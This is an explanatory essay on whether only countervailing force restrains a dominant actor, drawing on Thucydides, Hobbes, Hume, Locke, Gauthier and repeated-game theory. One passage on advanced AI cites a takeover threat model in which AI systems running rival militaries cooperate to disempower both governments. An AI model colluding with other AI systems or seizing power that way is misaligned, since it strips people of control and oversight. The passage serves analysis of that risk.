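# Balance-of-power realism and whether only countervailing force restrains a dominant actor

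## What does the claim that only force restrains the powerful say?

Balance-of-power realism is a school of thought about politics, chiefly between states. Its proponents hold that an agreement binds a powerful party only while others can punish a breach, and many conclude that no party should be allowed to become more powerful than the rest. James Madison and later constitutional theorists reasoned similarly about the branches of a government. The most famous early statement of the idea is in the history of the war between Athens and Sparta (431 to 404 BC) by Thucydides, an Athenian general.

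### Athens and Melos

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers against Melos, a small island in the Aegean. The Melians descended from Spartan colonists but had stayed out of the war until Athenian raids on their land turned them hostile. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys to talk to the island's leaders, and Thucydides records the exchange speech by speech. In Richard Crawley's translation, the envoys demanded that Melos either become a tribute-paying ally of Athens and keep its land, or fight.

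The envoys did not pretend that the demand was fair. They said that right is a question only for parties of equal power, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They also had a practical reason to reject neutrality for Melos, which was that leaving even a harmless island alone would make Athens look weak. Athens's subjects assumed that any city still independent had stayed so by being strong, and that Athens left such cities alone out of fear.

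The Athenians told the Melians to leave justice out of the discussion, so the Melians appealed to Athens's own interest. They said that everyone gains from a custom of fair dealing, and that Athens would need it badly if its empire ever fell. They argued that attacking one neutral would make enemies of the others, who would expect the same treatment. They also said that Sparta would be ashamed not to help its kin. The Athenians replied that the neutrals on the mainland felt too free to bother with precautions, and that the Spartans, who seldom attacked anyone without many allies, were unlikely to cross a sea that Athens controlled.

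Melos refused to submit and offered a treaty of neutrality. The Athenians walled the city in. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines and once got food through, but Thucydides records no Spartan force coming to help them. A Spartan army set out against Argos that winter but turned back at the frontier because the sacrifices were unfavorable. After Athens sent reinforcements and someone inside Melos turned traitor, the city surrendered. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists there.

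The envoys' line belongs to one side in an argument, so it shouldn't be treated as a law that Thucydides discovered. Scholars also dispute how much he reported speeches and how much he composed them. The classicist Mary Beard, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2010, attributes the necessity implied by "must" to Crawley's translation; in the Greek, the weak merely comply. Beard also notes that the book next describes Athens's disastrous expedition to Sicily, which made its defeat almost certain. The passage may well be meant to show Athenian arrogance.

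Even the condition about equals is open to argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* quotes a version in which people settle matters by justice only when both sides are "under equal compulsion". W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz, who wrote the entry, takes that to mean living under a common lawgiver. If so, Melos lacked a court, and a bigger navy would only have been a substitute for one.

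### Realism, anarchy and power

Realists generally see states as the main actors in world politics and think states care most about their own security and power. Their usual opponents, liberals or idealists, put more weight on shared norms and cooperation. Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau traced the struggle for power to human nature, while structural realists, who follow Kenneth Waltz, trace it to anarchy and the distribution of power. Realists can hold these views without thinking morality is a sham, and Morgenthau himself thought a purely political man would be a beast.

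Anarchy here means that no authority above states can enforce their agreements, not that there is chaos. If a supplier cheats a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper can sue, and officials will seize the supplier's goods if the court orders it. Their contract is enforceable because an outsider can compel both sides to keep it. Two states that sign a treaty have no such outsider, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that keeping it must continue to serve each side's interests.

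If only force restrains the powerful, their promises are hard to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, define a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries believe a state will uphold. Game theorists add that adversaries have reason to believe the pledge only if upholding it will be the rational choice when the time comes. A state may sincerely promise restraint today, but its sincerity gives rivals little assurance if everyone can see that it will be stronger in ten years and will then gain by breaking its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

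Power is the vaguest of these terms. In *Grand strategy*, an explainer for a think tank that wants the United States to do less abroad, Christopher McCallion (2024) lists the usual ingredients as economy, population and armed forces, and concedes that no single measure combines them. Power also weakens with distance and depends on how much each side cares about the outcome. Afghans have worn out Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, all vastly richer, because holding the country was not worth the effort to the invaders.

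*Countervailing force* is the capacity of others, alone or together, to inflict losses that an actor cares about. This capacity, rather than size as such, matters for restraint. A *dominant actor* is so much stronger than the others that none of them can stop it alone, but it may still face considerable countervailing force if they combine. *Rough parity* is a distribution of power in which no party could defeat the rest without unacceptable losses. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes started from a similar condition, in which individuals are too evenly matched for any one of them to claim a privilege. Parity in this sense does not require equal arsenals. McCallion observes that nuclear weapons have let each of the nine states that own them deter rivals, whatever the exact size of its stockpile.

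### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who quote the Athenian envoys with approval tend to shift between several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The *restraint claim* is that a dominant actor keeps agreements only as far as countervailing force would make it suffer for breaking them. The same pages of Thucydides offer a suggestive contrast between Sparta and Melos. Athens and Sparta were formally at peace in 416. When Athenian raiders at Pylos plundered the Spartans, Sparta allowed its people to plunder in return but did not renounce the treaty. These two powers could badly hurt each other and still had a peace, though a shabby one, while Melos could not hurt Athens and could not get a treaty at all.

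The *balancing claim* is that other actors will tend to combine or arm against one that grows too strong. McCallion's examples are the coalitions that defeated the Habsburgs, Napoleon and Nazi Germany. The *peace claim* is that rough parity makes war less likely than dominance does. Its supporters often point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union matched each other's arsenals for decades and never fought each other directly.

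Finally, the *parity proposal* is the recommendation to keep states, AI developers or AI systems at roughly equal power. Patell and Guest mention one version, in which the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities.

Melos shows how the restraint claim can hold while the balancing claim fails. If we take the Athenian envoys at their word, only force would have stopped Athens, but neither the neutral states nor Sparta sent any. Weak states may even join the stronger side, which political scientists call bandwagoning. In a speech at Davos, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), quoted the line about the strong and the weak and warned of a strong tendency among countries "to go along to get along". He added that compliance would not make them safe. Where that tendency prevails, a state meets less resistance as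 it grows, which makes the restraint claim much more alarming than it would be if coalitions were reliable.

Conversely, fear is enough to make states balance against a dominant neighbour, even if it would have kept every promise it made. They can't read its intentions and could lose their independence if they misjudge them, so they arm against it.

Thucydides' account is awkward for the claim that a balance of power brings peace. He attributed the war to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. The two blocs were fairly evenly matched, yet they fought on and off for 27 years. Dominance can also be peaceful. The Athenian envoys told the Melians that they would much rather rule them without trouble, and if Melos had given in, there would have been no siege, even though nothing would have restrained Athens. One can therefore believe that only force restrains the powerful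 and still prefer a single dominant state. The American strategists whom McCallion calls primacists think that dominance by the United States is stable, while his own side, the "restrainers", expects it to provoke coalitions that will end it.

Supporters of the parity proposal sometimes overlook its tension with the balancing claim. If others reliably combined against the strongest, parity would come about on its own and nobody would have to recommend it. The proposal is therefore most relevant where balancing fails. Someone who accepts all three factual claims might still reject it, because creating parity means holding back the leader or building up the laggards, and a state that sees either coming may decide to fight while it is still ahead.

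### Never, or not reliably?

The restraint claim has a strong and a weak version, and other Athenian envoys made both when they defended their empire in a speech at Sparta just before the war. In the Perseids text of the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, they say that nobody has ever let justice "hinder his ambition" when force offered a gain. They then ask for praise for people who "respect justice more than their position compels them to do". If the first statement were true, no such people would exist, so the two statements contradict each other.

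The envoys' first remark is a *strong* restraint claim, that nothing except countervailing force ever restrains a dominant actor. In principle, it would be refuted by a single case in which a dominant actor kept an agreement that it could have broken, knew it would gain by breaking, and had nothing to fear from anyone if it did. In practice, such a case is hard to establish because a determined defender of the claim can nearly always find a hidden cost. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a rebel city that had already surrendered, and reversed the decision the next day. Diodotus, the speaker who won the reversal, argued that if Athens slaughtered those who surrendered, the next rebels would hold out to the end. His argument appealed to Athens' interest, so a defender can find a cost even in this apparent act of unforced mercy. The strong claim becomes true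 by definition unless one says beforehand which costs count. The natural choice is to count only costs that other parties can impose, which excludes a leader's conscience or a habit of keeping one's word.

The *weak* restraint claim is that only countervailing force can be relied on to restrain the powerful. The Scottish philosopher David Hume took this view of constitutions in his eighteenth-century essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He argued that whoever designs a government should suppose every man a knave, because a people whose only security is its rulers' goodwill has no security at all. Hume found it strange that this maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. His explanation was that honour restrains individuals, but party members can count on their own side's applause for whatever serves it, and an assembly decides by majority, so self-interest needs to sway only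 most of its members. If he was right, the weak claim is safer to apply to governments and companies than to individuals.

Hume also supplied a difficult case. The House of Commons of his day controlled the money, and could have stripped the Crown of its powers one by one by attaching conditions to each grant. Hume thought Cicero or Tacitus would have predicted this, but it had not happened. He gave some credit to the honest members, but more to the offices that the Crown could hand out, because enough members wanted one to keep the House from going too far. It is unclear whether this counts as countervailing force, since the Crown could not have beaten the House in a contest of powers but could disappoint many of its members. A dominant body may be restrained by divisions among its own members, and neither version of the claim fits that possibility neatly.

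One kept promise does no damage to the weak claim. To refute it, one would need some other restraint, such as a law or a domestic institution, that held dependably when breaking an agreement would have paid, and that outsiders could recognise in advance. How dependable is dependable enough? That turns on the stakes. Suppose the weaker party puts the chance of a breach at *p* and the loss from it at *L*, and could prevent it by arming at a cost of *c*. Trust is then the cheaper course only if *p* × *L* is smaller than *c*. With one chance in twenty of a breach, trust is fine for a fishing treaty where the loss would be about the price of a patrol boat. If the loss would be a hundred times the cost of arming, the expected loss is five times that cost, and the weaker party should arm, even though it expects the promise to hold. (Threats fail too, of course, so the defender of the weak claim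 also has to show that force does better than the alternatives.)

Advanced AI has revived the question because it might remove countervailing force altogether. Coalitions were strong enough to beat would-be conquerors of Europe, but some writers think that whoever first builds AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and to keep that position. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, since the leader would have to bring the harm from retaliation below disastrous levels, but they warn that rivals might fear it enough to attack first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a lead may also matter little if competitors are only slightly behind. The leader might be a state. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal puts the American share of the world's AI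 computing clusters in May 2025 at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. The leader might also be a company. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra finds the top developers within a few months of one another but thinks the leading one could still gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI speeds up AI research. Or the leader might be the AI systems themselves. Cotra describes how the systems running two rival militaries could cooperate to disempower both governments.

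## Why did Hobbes need people to be roughly equal, and what if one agent cannot be hurt?

Hobbes made the best-known argument for the restraint claim in *Leviathan* (1651). He had lived through the English Civil War and wanted to show that people should submit to a government with unlimited authority. His argument starts from individuals who are about equally strong, although people often apply it to the powerful.

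### The argument, step by step

Chapters 13 to 17 run as follows, in Hobbes's own spelling.

1. People are roughly equal in ability. Hobbes admits that some are stronger or quicker than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by stealth ("secret machination") or by joining with others in the same danger.
2. Equal ability produces "equality of hope in the attaining of our Ends". If two people want something that they cannot both have, each thinks he might win it, and they become enemies.
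3. Hope on all sides breeds distrust, which Hobbes calls diffidence. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to come "with forces united" to take it. The most reasonable protection is "Anticipation", which means overpowering others first, until no remaining power is "great enough to endanger him". Even modest people have to do this, because a few enjoy conquest for its own sake and those who merely defend themselves will not last.
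4. The result is a war "of every man, against every man". War in this sense includes any period in which everyone knows that the others are ready to fight, much as bad weather means more than a shower or two. Nobody farms or trades, and life is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short".
5. Fear of death makes people want peace, and reason suggests terms for it, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. The first tells people to seek peace. The second tells each person to give up his right to everything if others will do the same, as far as "for Peace, and defence of himselfe he shall think it necessary". The third tells them to keep their covenants, or promises of future performance.
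6. Promises alone cannot end the war. A person who performs his part first has no assurance that the other will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle mens ambition". Hobbes repeats the point in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words".
7. People must therefore "conferre all their power and strength upon one Man, or upon one Assembly". This is the sovereign, whose punishments make it safe for everyone else to keep their word.

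The first step assumes only a weak form of equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* interprets Hobbes as assuming only that nobody is invulnerable or can expect to dominate the others. A strong man may beat a weak one nine times out of ten, but the weak one can still attack him while he sleeps.

Even this modest equality leads to war, since people with no hope of winning would not fight. It also makes peace on common terms attractive, since nobody can win outright. The first effect is a problem for anyone who cites Hobbes in favour of keeping parties equal, because he treats rough parity without a common power as a cause of war, which is close to the opposite of claiming that parity brings peace.

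Hobbes also thought that people could not protect themselves through alliances. In a small alliance, a few extra men on the other side decide the outcome, which tempts an attacker. Members of a large crowd without common direction get in one another's way. People who unite for one war fall out after the victory, when they no longer share an enemy. Hobbes does say that a group is large enough once its enemy's advantage is no longer so "visible and conspicuous" as to invite an attack. This is deterrence through rough parity, though he did not expect it to last.

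### Taking the equality premise away

Suppose one agent is a giant that nobody can hurt. No assassin can reach it while it sleeps, and all the others together could not overpower it.

The others are still roughly equal to one another, but not to the giant. They cannot hope to win land from it, so nobody sensible contests it, and the giant takes what it wants without a battle. Hobbes advised people to keep subduing others until nobody left could endanger them. The giant is in that position from the start, so it has no reason to distrust the others or attack them in self-defense. But Hobbes lists competition and glory as causes of quarrel alongside distrust, so the giant may still rob people for gain or humiliate them for pleasure.

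The argument is weakened most at the fifth and sixth steps. The second law of nature asks people to give up rights only as far as their own peace and defence require, and the giant can have both without giving up anything. The giant can also punish people who break their promises to it without facing punishment for breaking its own, and Hobbes says that such bonds get their strength "from Feare of some evill consequence upon the rupture". He even holds that a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. The giant could therefore extract binding promises from everyone else while having no reason to keep its own.

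Chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, appears to offer a second defence. Hobbes answers a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant when that pays, particularly when the gain would let a man ignore "the power of other men". Hobbes replies that in a state of war nobody can survive without "the help of Confederates". People will not knowingly admit a promise-breaker to their alliance, and it is unreasonable to rely on their mistakes for one's survival. This is a good answer to anyone who needs allies, but it fails for the giant, who needs none and so fits the case the Foole raised.

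In the same chapter, Hobbes also gives an argument that doesn't require people to be equal by nature. Even if they are unequal, he writes, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, and so "such equalitie must be admitted". The strong should therefore treat the weak as equals to get their agreement. But this gives an agent that cannot be hurt a reason to do so only if it would be worse off without that agreement.

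States fall between Hobbes's individuals and the giant. Hobbes described kings as standing in the "posture of Gladiators", with their weapons pointed at one another, and this comparison made him the standard example of a realist. He thought their situation less miserable than that of individuals without a government, because rulers who guard their frontiers also protect their subjects' work. But equality is much less plausible for states. A weak man can stab a strong one in bed, but Melos had no comparable way to destroy Athens. It could only hope for allies, who did not come. Hobbes had little to offer a state in that position. In the Renascence Editions text of chapter 30, he writes that between sovereigns there is "no court of natural justice, but in the conscience only".

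### Irresistible power

The agent that nobody can hurt appears in *Leviathan* as God. In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes derives God's right to rule from "Irresistible Power", not from human consent or gratitude for having been created. He reasons that everyone had a natural right to rule everyone else, but since nobody could enforce it, people gave it up for their own safety and set up a sovereign. Hobbes argues that "if there had been any man of Power Irresistible", that man would have had no reason to give up his right, and could have ruled and defended the others as he saw fit.

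Hobbes's example is Job, whom God afflicts although he has done nothing wrong. Job's friends infer that he must have sinned. God rejects this and asks Job where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes reads the question as an argument from power. He writes that the right to afflict people belongs to God "not as Creator, and Gracious; but as Omnipotent".

Hobbes uses "right" to mean only a liberty, so he is not predicting how an irresistible ruler would behave. His Christian readers believed on other grounds that God was good, but they would have had no such assurance about an irresistible man, whose subjects would have depended entirely on his discretion.

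### Hume's powerless creatures

A century later Hume reached a similar result without theology. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that, however badly we provoked them, we would never feel "the effects of their resentment". The laws of humanity, he thinks, would require us to treat them gently. Justice would require nothing, and they could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". (If AI systems ever become far more capable than people, people could be the creatures.)

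Hume argues that rules of justice, such as those about property, exist because they are useful and lapse where they are not. Such rules would be pointless, for instance, if everyone had everything in abundance. The strong gain nothing by restraining themselves towards creatures that cannot resist, so no rules of justice would arise between them. This condition is fairly narrow, since Hume's creatures are incapable of "all resistance". It excludes a party that could do even slight damage, though how much restraint a slight threat can produce is a separate question.

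Hume says that humans stand in this relation to animals, and that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them. The Europeans were wrong, but they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Gentle treatment was supposed to remain when justice lapsed, and it did not, so Hume's own example counts against the hope that kindness will restrain an invulnerable agent.

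Hume's other case is women. He thinks that men, when united, are strong enough to keep women in slavery everywhere, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" by charm. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that Hume's earlier *Treatise* had not made equality of power a condition of justice, although it discussed the special duties of chastity and modesty that convention placed on women. It was natural for him to wonder later whether women could be parties to such conventions, or whether men had agreed on them among themselves.

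### Bargains that leave out the powerless

Contractarians, who derive moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to, face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* quotes one of them, Jan Narveson, who says we have reason to accept morality because other people can prey on us and because everyone can gain from cooperation. An agent that cannot be hurt and needs no help has neither reason. Each party to the contract must be able to contribute something or at least threaten trouble, so the contract may exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

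David Gauthier worked out the most complete theory of this type in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he treats morality as the outcome of a bargain. He measures what each party gives up by its relative concession:

(*m* − *x*) / (*m* − *d*)

Here *m* is the most the party could get from the bargain, *x* is what it accepts, and *d* is what it would get if bargaining failed (its disagreement point). He argued that rational bargainers minimize the largest relative concession. If two people can produce 100 together and nothing apart, they split it 50–50, and each concedes half.

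Suppose that one of them could seize 80 by force, leaving the other with 10 and destroying 10 in the fight. If these are the disagreement points, they bargain only over the 10 that peace would save, and the split becomes 85 to 15. If the stronger party could take all 100 without any loss, there would be nothing to bargain over, and the formula would divide by zero. John Rawls described such bargains as "to each according to his threat advantage".

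Gauthier rejected such starting points. He adapted a proviso from John Locke, under which nobody may bring to the bargain anything they gained by making others worse off. He argued that people who accept terms under coercion will stop complying once the coercion ends. In his example, masters free their slaves on the understanding that the slaves will keep serving willingly, and soon find that they won't. But this argument gives a reason only to masters who have to stop coercing. A party that can coerce others forever with little effort doesn't need their willing compliance. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

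Many philosophers think that conclusion proves the theory wrong. Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), rejected mutual advantage as the basis of justice in favour of impartiality, which requires terms that people could reasonably accept whatever their bargaining power. Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the social contract*, also rejects mutual advantage among rough equals. She regards a person as a social and needy animal whose dignity does not depend on being productive, and would replace the contract with an account of the capabilities that justice should secure for everyone.

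Kantians hold that our duties to people do not shrink when those people have less power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, theories in this tradition start from the equal moral status of persons, based on their capacity for rational agency. That would protect Hume's creatures, who are rational, but it is less clear how it protects animals or people with serious cognitive impairments. Nussbaum also criticises the Kantian idea of the person on this ground.

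These philosophers have a strong case about what the powerful owe to the weak, but the restraint claim is about what the powerful will do. An Athenian general could have accepted all of these theories and still taken Melos. The theories count against the claim only if powerful agents act on such duties when nobody can make them, which is an empirical question.

### Locke's objection to the sovereign

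Hobbes's remedy for the war of all against all is to create a dominant actor. Locke objected in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people would be better off in the state of nature than under the arbitrary power of an absolute ruler. He argued that a man who faces one ruler with 100,000 men at his command is worse off than a man who faces 100,000 separate individuals. He compared people who accept absolute rule for protection to people who guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe being eaten by lions. Locke was arguing against the royalist Robert Filmer, but the objection fits Hobbes at least as well, because if only fear of punishment makes people keep their promises, nothing makes a sovereign whom no one can punish keep his.

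In *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, Hobbes argues that subjects covenant with one another, while the sovereign promises them nothing. If the sovereign did make a promise and someone accused him of breaking it, there would be no judge between them, and the dispute would be settled by force again. Hobbes allows that a sovereign may "commit Iniquity", but not injustice against his subjects, because they have authorised everything he does.

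Hobbes knew that this sounds alarming, so he offered some reassurance. He wrote that the worst a government does to its people is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war, and that rulers have no interest in weakening the subjects on whom their own strength depends. He also argued that if law limited the sovereign, someone would have to judge when he had overstepped the limit. That judge would be the real sovereign unless his authority were limited too, in which case he would need a judge of his own, and so on without end. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared the sovereign's powers.

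The comparison with civil war is persuasive only if civil war is the alternative. The regress of judges depends on each check needing another above it, and constitutional designers have tried to avoid this by having several bodies check one another. Hobbes's point about the ruler's interest matters more here, because it shows how a human sovereign differs from an irresistible one. A king needs subjects to work, pay taxes and fight. His power consists largely of their obedience, which they can withhold. Hobbes even lets subjects resist when their lives are in danger, and he holds that their duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them. This led Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary, to call Leviathan a "Rebell's Catechism".

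Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, argues that by the time he wrote *Leviathan*, Hobbes had come to distinguish a sovereign's authority from what he can actually get done, which can vary a great deal. So a sovereign with unlimited authority may still face considerable countervailing force. Locke's objection is much stronger against a ruler who doesn't need his subjects, because Hobbes's reassurance about the ruler's interest would no longer apply.

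### Is equality natural or made?

The weak man can kill the strong one by stealth because every human body is fragile, but killing him by confederacy depends on how people organise. Field finds that Hobbes, in his early political works, measured equality by individual strength, wit and knowledge, and gave allies little weight. By *Leviathan*, he thought of power as largely social and of people as constantly forming groups, even without covenants. This makes the claim of rough equality less secure, since strong people can find allies too. Hume's united men, for example, form a coalition that creates inequality.

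In a 1993 survey of 48 small-scale societies, including many foraging bands, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that people formed coalitions to hold down anyone who tried to dominate them. They criticised, mocked, disobeyed, moved away from or expelled bossy men, and occasionally killed them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file dominate the would-be leader. He discussed a killing from Richard Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A man named /Twi had killed three people, and the community ambushed him in daylight. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died the women joined them in stabbing the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

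If Boehm is right, people in these societies create equality and have to keep maintaining it. The evidence supports Hobbes's first step, in which coalitions of the weak can destroy the strong. It counts against his seventh step, because these groups restrained dominators without setting up a sovereign. It does not show how often such coalitions fail, since Boehm studied societies that anthropologists already regarded as egalitarian. Some foragers were not egalitarian, such as those on the north-west coast of North America, who had hereditary nobles and slaves.

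The !Kung could kill /Twi because he lived within range of their arrows and could not stop them from planning together. A dominator who could detect a plot early, buy off half the plotters or survive the arrows would be much harder to remove, however many people wanted him gone.

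## How strong a promise can the threat of punishment support?

The !Kung could kill /Twi with their arrows, while Hume's imagined creatures could not make anyone feel their resentment. Most weak parties are somewhere in between. A small state may be able to close its ports to a powerful neighbour without any hope of beating it in a war. Game theory offers a rough way to calculate how much good behaviour the threat of closing the ports can secure.

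### The gain now and the losses later

Suppose a strong state has promised its neighbours not to seize a disputed oil field. Each year it can keep the promise or break it. Let *g* be the state's gain from breaking the promise. Let *L* be the loss that the others can then impose in every later year, compared with what the state would have had by keeping it. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the state gives to next year relative to this year. (This is not the *d* in Gauthier's formula.) If *d* is 0.9, losing 10 next year is as bad as losing 9 this year.

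A state that breaks its promise collects *g* at once. If the punishment starts a year later and never ends, its cost in today's terms is

*S* = *dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* + …

Multiplying both sides by *d* gives the same series without its first term, so *dS* = *S* − *dL*. Solving for *S* gives *L* × *d* / (1 − *d*). The state therefore has no reason to break its word as long as

*g* ≤ *L* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

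With *d* = 0.9, *d* / (1 − *d*) equals 9. If the others can impose a loss *L* of 2 a year, the threat outweighs any gain up to 18. If they can impose a loss of only 0.1 a year, it outweighs gains only up to 0.9. So if the oil field is worth 5, the state leaves it alone in the first case and takes it in the second, though its character and promise are the same in both.

A slight threat can still support a large promise if the strong party is patient enough. An *L* of 0.1 outweighs a gain of 18 once *d* reaches about 0.9945. Hume's assumption that his creatures are incapable of all resistance therefore matters a good deal, because it makes *L* exactly zero. The right-hand side is then zero too, and greater patience doesn't help.

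The limit of 18 assumes that the others react to a breach within a year and can punish it forever. If the state can instead collect *g* every year for three years before anyone reacts, the limit for an *L* of 2 falls to about 5.4 a year. If the others react promptly but their power to punish shrinks by a fifth each year, the limit falls from 18 to about 6.4. A state that expects to outgrow its neighbours is in this second position, which the political scientist Robert Powell regards as an important cause of war.

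The main idea is older than game theory. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, writes that Hobbes in effect treated a single encounter, whereas Hume allowed for repeated dealings in which people give future benefits less weight. This is a little unfair to Hobbes, who told the Foole that a promise-breaker will later need confederates and not find any. The lack of confederates is part of *L* in the formula.

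### What punishment cannot take away

The folk theorem gives an upper limit on *L*. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, define a player's reservation value as the most it can get when all the other players do whatever hurts it most. They show that threats can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its reservation value, provided that the players are patient enough and, if there are more than two of them, that a technical condition holds. No equilibrium gives any player less than its reservation value on average, because a player whom an agreement would leave worse off than that can ignore it and make the best of the others' hostility every year.

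Suppose the strong state earns 10 a year under a treaty, and all the others together could push it down to 8. Then *L* cannot exceed 2. If they could push it down only to 9.9, *L* cannot exceed 0.1. The floor also limits what the treaty can ask for. In the second case, a treaty that left the state with 9.8 would not last, however patient the state was, because it could earn 9.9 even with all the others against it. If the others cannot hurt a state at all, its floor equals everything it could take, so it will keep no treaty that leaves it with less.

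Punishing usually harms the punishers too, and a threat they would not carry out adds nothing to *L*. Fudenberg and Maskin describe an early solution by James Friedman, in which everyone responds to a breach by acting as they would if they were to meet only once. This threat is credible because each player is then doing the best it can, given what the others do, but the punishment is often mild. Harsher punishments need a threat against anyone who fails to punish, another against anyone who fails to enforce that threat, and so on without end. Hobbes's regress of judges was similar, but here the same few players can serve at every level. Fudenberg and Maskin make such threats credible by punishing for a limited time and, in larger groups, rewarding those who took part. Manea, in the lecture slides *Repeated Games* (2016), adds that this fails if the punisher and the offender have identical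 payoffs, since nobody can then reward one without rewarding the other.

The theorem also allows many outcomes. One of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. As long as *d* is below one half, the players cheat in every period. At one half, cooperation becomes possible, but constant cheating remains an equilibrium. A large *L* therefore makes restraint possible without ensuring it. The others must also withhold punishment while the strong party behaves. Neighbours who impose an embargo whatever it does have already used up their *L* and have nothing left to threaten it with.

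### Losses that need no army

In the formula, *L* need not come from weapons. Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, gives the example of medieval merchants, who ran their own courts but could not jail anyone. A fish wholesaler, John of Homing, sold herring based on a three-barrel sample. His fellow merchants found that he had mixed in sticklebacks and rotten fish, and he made good the difference because they would otherwise have stopped dealing with him. Rutten (1997), in *Anarchy Order and the Law*, discusses diamond merchants, ranchers and farmers who also keep order without relying on the state.

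Ostracism clearly worked on John, but he was one wholesaler among many. A merchant who controlled most of the herring trade would have been much harder to shut out. The economist Peter Leeson has studied a less equal relationship, between nineteenth-century African bandit traders and the villages they traded with. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces an essay by Leeson, mentions these traders' credit institutions. In Leeson's account, armed caravans could easily have robbed the villages, but the villagers kept few goods in store and sold on credit. A caravan had to pay first, and it would lose what it was owed unless it left the villagers alive and free to gather the ivory or rubber.

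Withheld cooperation can hurt a stronger party in the same way. Workers can strike, and subjects can stop paying taxes, which is partly why Hobbes's king had to care about his subjects. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, counts lawsuits, strikes, takeover contests and family quarrels as forms of conflict, along with war.

Reputation can lead third parties to punish a breach. Suppose a strong state has twenty trading partners, each able to impose a loss of only 0.1 a year. If it cheats one of them and the rest keep trading, the threat outweighs gains only up to 0.9. If the other nineteen also withdraw, *L* is 2 and the limit goes back up to 18. Joint action can thus restrain an actor far stronger than any single opponent. But the partners have to agree on what counts as a breach, and each has to expect the others to act. This difficulty is central to Barry Weingast's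 model of how citizens restrain a government. Reputation can also work against restraint, as at Melos, where the Athenian envoys feared looking weak.

If *force* in the restraint claim means armed force, Leeson's caravans are a counterexample, since they dealt honestly with people who could not fight them. If it means any loss that others can impose, the caravans are consistent with the claim, which becomes more plausible. But the claim then gives much less support to the usual realist advice, because equality in arms would be only one way of keeping *L* high, and a weak state could instead protect itself by being a valued customer. This broader claim still has content as long as conscience and habit do not count towards *L*.

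Commercial losses, unlike military ones, depend on the strong party wanting something from the others. If it learns to make what it used to buy, *L* falls even though nobody has disarmed.

### How decisive is a larger force?

What a weaker side's arms add to *L* depends on how reliably the larger force wins. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, works with a formula from the economist Gordon Tullock. If two sides commit forces *C*₁ and *C*₂, their chances of winning are in the ratio

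*p*₁ / *p*₂ = (*C*₁ / *C*₂)ᵐ

The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in forces is. If *m* is 3, a side with twice its opponent's forces has odds of 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1, and wins eight times out of nine. The table gives its chance of winning for other values of *m*.

| Advantage in forces | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 51% | 52% | 57% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 89% |
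| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |

As *m* grows without limit, the larger force always wins, as Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat assume. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that *m* was higher in the Thirty Years' War, with its large armies and artillery, than among the feudal levies of medieval Europe. At *m* = 0.5, a side outnumbered ten to one still wins about a quarter of the time. Hobbes's remark that the weakest can kill the strongest may be more convincing as a claim that *m* is low between individuals than that they are equally strong.

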